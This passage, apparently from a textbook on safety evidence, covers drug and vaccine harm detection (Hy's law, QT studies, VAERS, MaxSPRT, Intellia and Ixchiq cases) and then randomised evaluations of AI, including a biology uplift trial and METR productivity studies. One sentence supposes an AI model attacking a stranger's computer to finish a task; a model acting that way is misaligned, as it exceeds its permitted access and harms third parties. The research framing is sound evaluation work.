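
Suppose the woman was taking the drug. Six weeks is a plausible delay for liver injury, whereas jaundice an hour after the first pill would almost certainly have another cause. Her doctors stop the drug and see whether she recovers. Recovery is some evidence that the drug caused the injury, but viral hepatitis also usually clears up by itself.

The most convincing evidence would be a second bout of jaundice after she took the drug again, because a coincidence is unlikely to happen twice. But a second injury can develop faster and be worse than the first, so doctors rarely restart a drug that may have damaged the liver.

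Reviewers also look for other causes of the liver injury, such as gallstones, alcohol, a paracetamol overdose or a virus, but they can only exclude causes they test for. When US researchers tested stored blood from 318 patients with suspected drug-induced liver injury, 9 had signs of recent infection with hepatitis E, which few American doctors had thought to look for.

Doctors weighing the same facts often disagree. In 1981 a Toronto team led by the pharmacologist Cláudio Naranjo asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 suspected drug reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Pairs of assessors agreed on only 38 to 63% of the cases. The team then gave them a questionnaire with points for each answer, and agreement rose to 83 to 92%. The woman would get two points for the timing, one for recovering after she stopped the drug and two for having no other apparent cause.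 Her total of five would make the drug a "probable" cause. But assessors who follow the same rules can agree and still be wrong about a patient.

For common illnesses, comparing totals between the trial arms is much more reliable than judging cases one at a time. People who have heart attacks are often old, smokers or diabetic, so a doctor could reasonably blame something other than the drug in every case. In the VIGOR trial, the difference between 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen was much harder to dismiss.

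US rules changed in 2010 to reflect this. One case may be enough for a report if the illness is uncommon and often caused by drugs, as severe liver injury is. If the illness is common among the trial's patients even without the drug, the sponsor should report it when comparing totals shows that it occurs more often on the drug. Many sponsors kept sending single cases. FDA reviewers who checked 160 urgent reports on cancer drugs from 2015 found only 22 informative. A regulator that receives thousands of uninformative reports may overlook the important ones.

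### Hy's law

Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood. Many drugs cause mild leaks that stop even if the patient keeps taking them. Tacrine, an early Alzheimer's drug, raised one of these enzymes to more than three times the normal limit in about a quarter of patients, but very rarely caused liver failure.

Bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, is a more worrying sign. The liver normally clears it from the blood and has a lot of spare capacity. If bilirubin builds up because drug-damaged cells can no longer clear it, the patient has lost much of that reserve. The American liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that at least one in ten patients with this combination died. The FDA turned his observation into a test for trials, **Hy's law**. A patient is a Hy's law case if:

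- the enzyme ALT or AST is at least three times the upper limit of normal
- total bilirubin is more than twice the upper limit
- blood tests show no sign of a blocked bile duct at the outset
- doctors can find no other cause.

The FDA also expects a drug that damages the liver to cause more enzyme rises than a placebo does. As a rough rule, such a drug will cause one liver failure or death for every ten Hy's law cases. Registries in Spain and Sweden support this ratio: about 12% of patients with this kind of jaundice died or needed a transplant.

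Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and two become Hy's law cases. That is a rate of 1 in 1,500, which implies liver failure or death in about

1/1,500 × 1/10 = 1 in 15,000

At that rate, there was only an 18% chance of seeing at least one such outcome in the trial. If a million people later took the drug, about 67 would die or lose their livers. That estimate rests on only two cases, so its 95% interval runs from 8 to 240, even if the one-in-ten ratio is exactly right. The FDA regards one Hy's law case as worrying and two as highly predictive of severe injury in wider use.

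If there were no Hy's law cases among the 3,000, the rule of three would put their rate below 1 in 1,000, and the rate of liver failure below about 1 in 10,000. Without the milder sign, researchers would need 30,000 people to establish that. (Researchers have tried to forecast rare failures of AI models from milder measurements in a similar way.)

In trials of the diabetes drug troglitazone, two of the 2,510 people who took it developed jaundice and none had liver failure. Under Hy's law, that rate of jaundice implies about one liver failure per 12,500 users, or about 150 among the 1.9 million Americans who took the drug between 1997 and 2000. Doctors reported 94 liver failures, and voluntary reports miss many cases. The prediction was accurate enough to have justified much more caution in 1997.

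A trial without Hy's law cases can give false reassurance. Trial staff usually stop the drug when a patient's liver enzymes rise steeply, which may prevent jaundice that would develop in ordinary practice, where doctors test less often. Hy's law also works poorly in people whose livers are already diseased.

### The QT interval

The QT interval on an electrocardiogram is the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover electrically, usually about 400 milliseconds. Some drugs delay this recovery, which can set off torsades de pointes, a rapid heart rhythm that sometimes kills. This rhythm is far too rare to show up in most trials. The allergy drug terfenadine lengthened the QT interval by about 6 milliseconds on average, but by about 82 milliseconds in people who also took the antifungal drug ketoconazole, which blocks the breakdown of terfenadine. Terfenadine's makers withdrew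 it in the United States in 1998, after some patients taking it had died.

Since 2005 an international guideline has called for a dedicated QT study of most new drugs, usually in healthy volunteers. The drug passes if researchers can be 95% confident that its largest average effect on the QT interval is below 10 milliseconds. Many studies include moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the interval, to check that the measurements can detect an effect that small.

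The test produces false positives, partly because the QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up and researchers have to correct for this. Two common corrections are

QT / √RR (Bazett) and QT / ∛RR (Fridericia)

where RR is the time between heartbeats in seconds. Take a heart beating 100 times a minute, so that RR is 0.6, with a QT of 340 milliseconds. Bazett's formula gives 439 and Fridericia's gives 403. Bazett's overcorrects at high heart rates, so a drug that merely speeds up the heart can appear to delay its recovery.

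Even a real delay may be harmless. The angina drug ranolazine lengthens the QT interval slightly, but in a trial of 6,560 patients it did not increase deaths or dangerous rhythms. It also blocks a second electrical current, which seems to prevent the delay from triggering torsades. A company that drops a drug because of its QT result may therefore be abandoning a safe one, and won't find out because it has stopped testing the drug.

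A QT result is weaker evidence than a Hy's law case. A patient with drug-induced jaundice has already lost some liver function, whereas a long QT interval is only one step towards a dangerous rhythm, and there is no ratio like Hy's law's one in ten for estimating deaths from the number of milliseconds by which a drug lengthens the interval. A normal QT result doesn't prove that a drug is safe for the heart either. Encainide and flecainide, the drugs that killed patients in CAST, are dangerous mainly because they slow the spread of electrical signals through damaged hearts.

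### Fialuridine

In the spring of 1993, doctors at the National Institutes of Health began giving 15 people with chronic hepatitis B a planned six-month course of fialuridine, an antiviral drug. Patients in earlier trials had taken it for at most four weeks, and the amount of virus in their blood had fallen sharply.

In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The doctors stopped the drug in everyone, but seven of the 15 patients suffered severe liver damage that kept getting worse. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

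The usual ways of judging a single case would have suggested that the drug was not the cause. The harm came after weeks of apparently successful treatment, patients did not recover when they stopped taking the drug, and all of them had another possible cause, since hepatitis B itself can destroy the liver. Rises in liver enzymes were also an ambiguous warning, because the immune system kills infected liver cells as it clears the virus, so a rise can mean that the treatment is working.

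Hy's law would not have helped much, because the patients' enzymes often rose only modestly. Fialuridine damaged the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not revealed the danger. Researchers later reproduced the toxicity in woodchucks, which carry a related virus, but only after weeks of dosing.

Investigators disagreed about whether the doctors should have noticed sooner. An FDA review found possible signs of toxicity in the earlier trials, including deaths that doctors had attributed to other causes. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, later concluded that the researchers had not been negligent. Both findings can be right, because each death had a reasonable explanation at the time and the pattern was visible only when someone reviewed the deaths together. A control group of similar patients would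 have shown whether such deaths and enzyme rises were unusual.

But a control group would not have protected the first patients on the long course. The doctors could have limited the damage by starting three patients and enrolling more only after those three had finished treatment. That would have delayed the trial by at least six months and still put three people at risk.

### A pausing rule in use

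A pausing rule doesn't require proof that the drug caused the harm. The company Intellia had one in its trials of nex-z, a treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart or nerves. A single infusion uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off the gene for that protein in the liver. The effect is meant to be permanent, so doctors can't withdraw the treatment if something goes wrong.

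A man in his eighties received nex-z on 30 September 2025 in the MAGNITUDE trial. On 24 October Intellia Therapeutics received a report that he had raised bilirubin and a Grade 4 rise in liver enzymes, which normally means more than 20 times the upper limit of normal. This met the protocol's pausing criteria. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced on 27 October that it had stopped dosing and screening patients in both MAGNITUDE and a smaller trial, MAGNITUDE-2.

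More than 650 people had enrolled in the first trial and 47 in the second. Intellia estimated that over 450 of them had received nex-z. It could only estimate because the trials were blinded, but MAGNITUDE assigned two people to the drug for each one on placebo and MAGNITUDE-2 assigned equal numbers, so

650 × 2/3 + 47 × 1/2 ≈ 457

The pause could not help those people, but it protected the roughly 370 who were still due to receive the drug in MAGNITUDE, whose planned enrolment was about 1,200.

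The FDA put both trials on clinical hold on 29 October, so Intellia could no longer restart them on its own. The man died on 5 November. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) reported his death the next day and added that fewer than 1% of MAGNITUDE's participants had had Grade 4 enzyme rises. The denominator for that percentage includes people on placebo. If there were six cases, all in people on the drug, the rate among treated patients was about 1.4%. MAGNITUDE-2 had no such cases, but with only about 24 people treated, the true rate could have been as high as 12%.

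According to Clinical Trials Arena, Intellia's chief executive later said that the man had gone to hospital with abdominal pain, surgeons had found a perforated ulcer, and he had died after developing sepsis. The company says that the liver injury did not cause his death. Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* calls the injury a Hy's law case and reports that the company thinks nex-z probably caused it. One such case among 450 people is a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 80. The one-in-ten ratio may not apply, because it comes mostly from drugs that patients could stop taking.

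BioSpace's *Intellia Pauses Phase III ATTR Trials for CRISPR Gene Therapy* describes two earlier warnings. A patient in a phase 1 trial had a marked enzyme rise in 2022, and another patient had a Grade 4 rise in May 2025. Intellia kept dosing after the May case, which analysts at the bank BMO called a "non-concern". With hindsight, the analysts were too relaxed, although a rise in enzymes alone is a much weaker warning sign than a rise in both enzymes and bilirubin.

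Intellia Therapeutics (2026) announced on 27 January that the FDA had lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 after the company agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely. The hold on MAGNITUDE ended about five weeks later. The new precautions include giving short courses of steroids if liver enzymes rise soon after the infusion and excluding people with certain liver abnormalities (Intellia Therapeutics, 2026). MAGNITUDE now also excludes people with very weak hearts or recent cardiovascular instability, so it will provide less evidence about the patients who may want the treatment most.

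Both trials resumed enrolment in the second quarter of 2026. In August, Intellia Therapeutics reported a genetic analysis of more than 600 patient samples. The highest enzyme rises had occurred in carriers of one variant of an HLA gene. HLA genes help the immune system recognise foreign material, so the injury may be an immune reaction. The company plans to give patients and investigators their test results. It has not said how many carriers had no such rise, so carriers can't judge the risk of accepting an irreversible infusion.

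## Finding harms after approval

A regulator has to approve or refuse a drug while some of its harms are still unknown. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). After approval, many more people take the drug, some for years. They include people who were too old or too ill to join the trials.

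Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed for a median of 11.7 years 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They found that 32% had a significant safety event after approval (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), 59 FDA safety communications and 3 withdrawals. So the FDA usually responds to a new harm by changing its advice and leaving the drug on sale.

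These figures count FDA actions, so they leave out any harm that nobody has recognised. Safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Hurried reviewers may have missed problems, but the difficult applications may also have taken longest to review.

### Spontaneous reports

Regulators learn of many unexpected harms from **spontaneous reports**, which doctors, patients and companies send when someone falls ill after using a product. In the United States, reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and FDA run together. Anyone can file a report without showing that the vaccine caused the illness. Spontaneous reporting covers the whole population and can detect harms that no one thought to look for.

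The reports vary greatly in quality. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes the 13,725 reports that VAERS had processed by 21 April 2021, 97% of them not serious. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, reviewers had confirmed four and were still examining four more. Of 88 reported deaths, reviewers had death certificates for only 12, and in 34 cases they knew only that the person had been found dead.

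Doctors report only some cases, and the share they report is unknown. They are more likely to report an illness that is severe, strange or sudden than one that their patients often get anyway. Publicity can also cause a burst of reports even when the number of people falling ill hasn't changed.

Reports also come without a denominator, the number of people who used the product. Collections of AI incident reports also lack this number. Even when it is known, comparing reports with the background rate can mislead if the two cover different lengths of time. By early April 2021, European regulators had received 222 reports of clots in the brain's venous sinuses or the abdominal veins among 34 million people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, or 6.5 per million. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* suggests that this could be within the normal range, since the two conditions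 together affect 3 to 23 people per million per year. But the vaccine had been in use for only about three months, and in that time even the highest background rate would produce fewer than 6 cases per million.

### The reporting odds ratio

Without a denominator, analysts can still ask whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This is **disproportionality analysis**. Suppose a database contains these reports:

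| | Liver failure | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 |

The **reporting odds ratio** is the odds that a report about the new drug concerns liver failure, divided by the same odds for all other drugs:

(20/980) / (1,000/199,000) ≈ 4.1

The 95% interval, calculated on the log scale as for a relative risk, runs from 2.6 to 6.4. The standard error on that scale is √(1/20 + 1/980 + 1/1,000 + 1/199,000), or 0.23.

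This result would be a **safety signal**, meaning evidence strong enough to call for investigation of a possible harm. It does not mean the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. If the drug were harmless to the liver, there would normally be about 5 reports of liver failure alongside 995 others. A news story that made doctors four times as likely to report liver failure in patients taking the drug would raise the 5 to 20 and the ratio to 4.0.

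A real harm can also fail to raise the ratio. If the drug also caused a common rash, and doctors sent in 4,000 reports of it, the same 20 liver failures would give a ratio of only 0.8. The result also depends on the comparison group. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* compares reports about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, with reports about hernia mesh, a wider group of mesh products and all other devices. A very broad comparison may show only that implants have different problems from other kinds of device, such as thermometers.

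### Searching health records

In **active surveillance**, researchers search medical and insurance records for everyone who received a product and count the illnesses that followed, rather than waiting for reports. CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink does this for vaccines, using records from a group of US healthcare organisations. The FDA's Sentinel system covers both drugs and vaccines. In Sentinel, insurers and hospitals keep their own records in a common format, run the FDA's queries on them and return the results. A study using a pilot version of Sentinel found RotaTeq's small risk of bowel obstruction.

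The simplest analysis compares the observed number of cases with the number expected from the background rate. That rate has to come from other people or earlier years, so the comparison can mislead. When the Datalink's developers tested their system, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials had led them to expect the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

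In a **self-controlled** design, researchers compare how often the same people fall ill just after a dose and at other times. Suppose 10 people had a stroke in the 28 days after vaccination and 25 had one in 140 other days. The rate ratio is (10/28) / (25/140), or 2. Sex, genes and long-standing illness can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both periods. But people may postpone a vaccination when they feel ill, which makes them look healthier than usual in the weeks after a dose. The design also suits sudden illnesses much better than slow ones such as cancer. A British analysis of this kind found that clots in the brain's venous sinuses were 1.93 times as frequent in the 28 days after AstraZeneca's vaccine (95% interval 1.20 to 3.11), with no increase after Pfizer's, according to *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events*.

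The Datalink tests its data every week, so it needs protection against false alarms, as a trial with interim analyses does. It uses the **maximised sequential probability ratio test** (MaxSPRT). At each look, analysts find the relative risk that fits the data best and calculate how much better it explains them than a relative risk of 1. If c is the number of cases observed and μ the number expected, the measure is

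c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

and it counts as zero when c is no larger than μ. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out, analysts fix a critical value before surveillance begins and declare a signal as soon as the measure exceeds it.

Suppose investigators plan to continue monitoring until they would expect ten cases. For a 5% type I error, the critical value is about 3.47. When they expect two cases, observing six would give a test statistic of 2.6 and no signal, while seven would give 3.8 and a signal. Six cases would have been enough if they had tested only once, at that point.

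The test limits false alarms caused by chance, but it can't correct a wrong background rate. It also assumes that data stay the same once analyzed, but health records often change later. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* proposes ways to allow for these changes.

### Six blood clots in April 2021

Johnson & Johnson tested its Covid-19 vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people, half of whom received it. One dose prevented about two thirds of moderate to severe cases, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April CDC and FDA (2021) recommended a pause. By then more than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, and six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the venous sinuses of the brain together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting.

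Six cases were enough because this combination hardly ever occurs. In Finland's national registers, *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* found a background rate of 0.18 cases per million people in 28 days. For 6.8 million people that gives

6.8 × 0.18 ≈ 1.2 expected cases

and the chance of six or more is about one in 600. The true chance was probably smaller, since many recipients had had their dose less than 28 days earlier, and doctors might not have reported every case. Low platelets are also a strange accompaniment to clots, because they normally cause bleeding. European doctors had just described the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology, so the six cases were not merely the most striking coincidence among hundreds of possible ones.

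By 21 April, 7.98 million doses had been given and there had been 15 confirmed cases since the vaccine's authorisation. All were in women, three of whom had died. The reported rate was 7.0 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*).

The trial had produced one case, in a man under 50, which could not have shown that young women were at greatest risk. At the overall rate of 1.9 per million, the chance of at least one case among 22,000 vaccinated people was about 4%. A trial would have needed about 1.6 million vaccinated participants to raise that chance to 95%.

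During the pause, health officials told doctors how to recognise the syndrome and warned them not to treat it with heparin, the usual drug for clots. Meanwhile, CDC's advisers compared the risk with the benefits of vaccination over one month. The figures are per million doses:

| | Hospital admissions prevented | Covid-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
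| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. They had a good argument. The table compares the vaccine with no vaccine, but most young women could have had Pfizer's or Moderna's instead, and nobody had reported the syndrome after either. In May 2022 the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

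The pause reduced the share of Americans willing to have the paused vaccine from 49% to 19%. Surveys gave conflicting results about the effect on vaccination in general. In one, 40% of people said they were more likely to get a Covid-19 vaccine than a month before, but in another, about half of unvaccinated people said they had become less likely to get one.

### If it had been heart attacks

Americans have roughly 800,000 heart attacks a year. At that rate, 6.8 million adults would have about 1,600 in any 28 days, and chance would move that number by about 40 either way. Six extra heart attacks would be too few to detect, and the vaccine would have to cause about 110 for there to be an 80% chance of detecting a rise.

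Even 110 extra cases would be a rise of only 7%. Differences in age or general health between vaccinated people and everyone else could easily produce a rise that size, so it would be hard to interpret. Spontaneous reports would help little, because doctors seldom blame a product for a heart attack. This is partly why Vioxx stayed on sale for so long.

Health records make such harms easier to find if researchers know which illness to look for. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Brown and colleagues ran MaxSPRT on six years of past records from about eight million insured Americans. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no false alarm for two drugs chosen as harmless comparisons. The five included rofecoxib (Vioxx), and a second analysis of the same data, comparing rofecoxib with two other painkillers, gave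 consistent results. But Brown and colleagues already knew which illness to look for with each drug.

### Ixchiq

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain, and the pain sometimes lasts for years. The vaccine contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA approved it in November 2023 based on a surrogate endpoint, the level of antibodies in the blood. FDA officials used experiments in monkeys to set the required level. They also ordered the maker, Valneva, to confirm the clinical benefit in later studies.

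In the main trial, 46 of 3,082 vaccinated people (1.5%) had serious adverse events, compared with 8 of 1,033 (0.8%) on placebo. The relative risk was 1.9, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.1, and investigators attributed only two of the events to the vaccine. People 65 or older made up 11% of the vaccinated participants (346 people) but received an estimated 53% of doses in ordinary use in the United States.

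In 2024, VAERS received six serious reports, all about men of 65 or over who had fallen ill three to five days after vaccination. Hills, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine*, estimate the rate from sales:

6 / (13,891 × 0.527) ≈ 82 per 100,000

At a rate of 82 per 100,000 (interval 30 to 180), the trial had only a 25% chance of including at least one such case among its older participants. De Sá, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults*, also used worldwide reports, which raised the estimated chance to 40%. They calculated that older people had about seven times as many serious reports per dose as younger people (interval 3.0 to 17.5). Some of that gap could arise because older people are often ill anyway, or because doctors watched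 them more closely.

An 84-year-old man on the French island of Réunion developed a fever three days after vaccination and later died of a brain illness. *Fatal Adverse Event After VLA1553 Chikungunya Vaccination in an Elderly Patient* reports that doctors sequenced the virus in his blood and spinal fluid and identified the vaccine strain, which made coincidence much less plausible. While the argument in the Johnson & Johnson case depended on counting cases, this single case provided strong evidence that the vaccine can cause fatal disease. It could not show how often that happens.

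European and American authorities paused the vaccine's use in older people in May 2025. Both had lifted their pauses by early August, but on 22 August the FDA suspended the licence, citing 21 hospital admissions, three deaths and the lack of confirmed clinical benefit (FDA, 2025). In January Valneva withdrew its US licence application, after the FDA had blocked further trials because of a newly reported case abroad (Valneva, 2026). In June European authorities kept the vaccine, but only for people aged 12 and over at high risk of infection (EMA, *Ixchiq*, 2026). Britain withdrew its authorisation in October because the benefits for UK travellers no longer outweighed the risks (MHRA, *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine*, 2026).

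The regulators had much the same evidence, but the value of the vaccine depends heavily on who takes it. Hills and colleagues put hospital admissions after vaccination at 68 per 100,000 older people. Suppose that chikungunya puts a tenth of infected older people in hospital and that the vaccine prevents 90% of infections. Vaccination then prevents more admissions than it causes only if the risk of infection exceeds

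0.00068 / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.8%

A short trip would usually carry a much smaller risk of infection, while a large outbreak could infect a third of an island's residents. Withdrawing the vaccine from travellers while keeping it for people in outbreaks is therefore consistent. However, the 90% efficacy figure is a guess, because no field trial has measured how well Ixchiq prevents the disease. If efficacy were 45%, the threshold would double. The case for keeping the vaccine for outbreaks would be stronger if Valneva had completed the confirmatory studies.

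Valneva (2026) disagreed with the British decision, saying it relied on safety data that were already known. By October, people had received about 187,000 doses worldwide. More than 61,000 went to adults aged 18 to 59 in a Brazilian pilot programme, where the company says it has found no new safety problem. That is some reassurance for younger adults, but the programme excludes the age group in which most of the serious cases occurred.

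## Randomised trials and controlled comparisons of AI systems

Many AI systems help or harm people only through what their users do. A program that reads mammograms, for example, can't help a patient unless a doctor acts on its result. Researchers can measure such a system's effect by randomly choosing who gets to use it, as in a drug trial. They can study the AI model's own behaviour, such as whether it would attack a stranger's computer to finish a task, in experiments without human participants.

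| What researchers assign | Control | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People | The same work with ordinary tools, such as a search engine | Share of people who succeed |
| Tasks | Similar tasks that the same people do without AI | Time taken |
| Patients or clinics | Usual care | Deaths, illness or readmissions |
| Prompts (the text a model receives) | The same model with a different prompt | How often the model does a particular thing |

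Experiments on a model have a great advantage over medicine because researchers can start the model twice from the same point, change a single sentence and compare the results, which no doctor can do with a patient. A model's output varies from run to run, so they repeat each version many times. Those repetitions are like giving many doses to one patient, so they are little help in predicting how another model would behave.

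### Novices in a biology laboratory

An **uplift trial** is a randomised trial that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. A large improvement is worrying if the task is a step towards a biological weapon. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, outscore experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that a beginner could use a model to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless materials in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

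The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet. In addition, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had computers that blocked AI tools. Everyone had four hours' training in using language models before being assigned to a group, so training could not explain a difference between the arms.

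An independent statistician made the draw at a time fixed in advance, using numbers from a public source, so nobody could repeat it until they got the result they wanted. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because couriers delivered the samples under coded names with the two arms mixed together.

The primary endpoint was success at growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues analysed people in the arm they were assigned to, and counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

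The trial found no significant benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. Its designers had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of 2.1, and even that ratio lies inside the interval. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

The absolute difference in success rates is more informative. Its rough 95% interval runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, which excludes the 22-point gain the designers expected. The models of mid-2025 therefore did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work in eight weeks. But if thousands of people tried to make a virus, doubling even a low success rate would double the number who succeeded.

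A trial meant to reassure people about a harm should set an upper limit on that harm in advance and aim to rule out anything above it, as the RotaTeq trial did. If 6.6% of people succeed in both arms, the trial would need about 460 people per arm to have 80% power to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

The trial's other results suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% without it (relative risk 1.25, interval about 0.97 to 1.60). The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Using a model that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the primary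 result.

It is hard to say how the findings would apply to a real attempt. A real attempt would be harder because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do. But practised users might have got more from the models. Two fifths of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

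### Software developers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomised tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Since every programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between them could not distort the comparison.

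Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This mismatch is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions. The programmers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI, but any bias from their beliefs would probably have favoured AI. The interval comes close to zero, though, and a result from 16 experts working on familiar projects may not apply to other programmers.

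METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, it estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR considers these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted chance to decide whether they could use AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to persuade programmers to take part.

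Because equipoise had failed, the trial missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, although randomisation still gave a fair comparison for the tasks that programmers submitted. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports that explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for the tasks on which programmers had predicted a large benefit.

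Some programmers also abandoned tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. This is a more serious problem because it makes the two groups of tasks different after randomisation. If programmers dropped the slowest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop programmers from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but it would make recruitment harder and reduce statistical power.

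### Accuracy as a surrogate endpoint

The biology tests that language models passed were a surrogate for what novices could do with a model's help, and the laboratory trial suggests they were a poor one. Medical AI has the same problem on a much larger scale. Lunde (2026) examined the 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial (one that follows patients forward in time), and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

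Some of the other devices may have had unregistered trials, and a program that only measures an image may not need a trial of its effect on survival. Companies can often get clearance by showing that a device resembles one already on sale. Still, three is a very small number for products that doctors use to make decisions about patients.

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) counted 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026, about 31% of them randomised. But 38% were still checking predictions against past records, and another 21% ran the AI silently alongside normal care, where it could not affect anyone. Universities and other non-profit institutions sponsored 83% of the studies, which may help explain why so few concern products on the market.

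Accuracy is a poor surrogate for patient benefit when the benefit also depends on something else, such as whether doctors act on a program's alerts. Suppose an old program detects 80 of 100 cases of sepsis and doctors act on 95% of its correct alerts, so 76 patients get prompt treatment. A new program detects 90 cases, but doctors find its alerts harder to interpret and act on only 80% of the correct ones, so 72 patients get prompt treatment, four fewer than with the old program.

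Even accuracy is hard to measure in chatbots, because a medical question can have many good answers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, recommends measuring accuracy, safety and usefulness separately. An accurate answer can still be dangerous or too complicated for a patient to use.

Developers increasingly use a second AI model, an AI judge, to grade such answers. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, show how a judge can agree with doctors on most answers and still miss the unsafe ones. Suppose doctors rate 5 of 100 medical notes unsafe. A judge that passes all five, and wrongly fails five safe notes, still agrees with the doctors on 90 of the 100. In one evaluation they describe, judges passed 89 to 100% of the answers that doctors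 had rated unsafe.

The surrogate gets worse if developers use it to choose between versions of a model, because they will favour versions whose errors the judge overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one on cases not used in development, with assessors who do not know which version produced which answer. For high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, they also recommend a prospective study in the setting where doctors will use the system.

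### Replaying an incident

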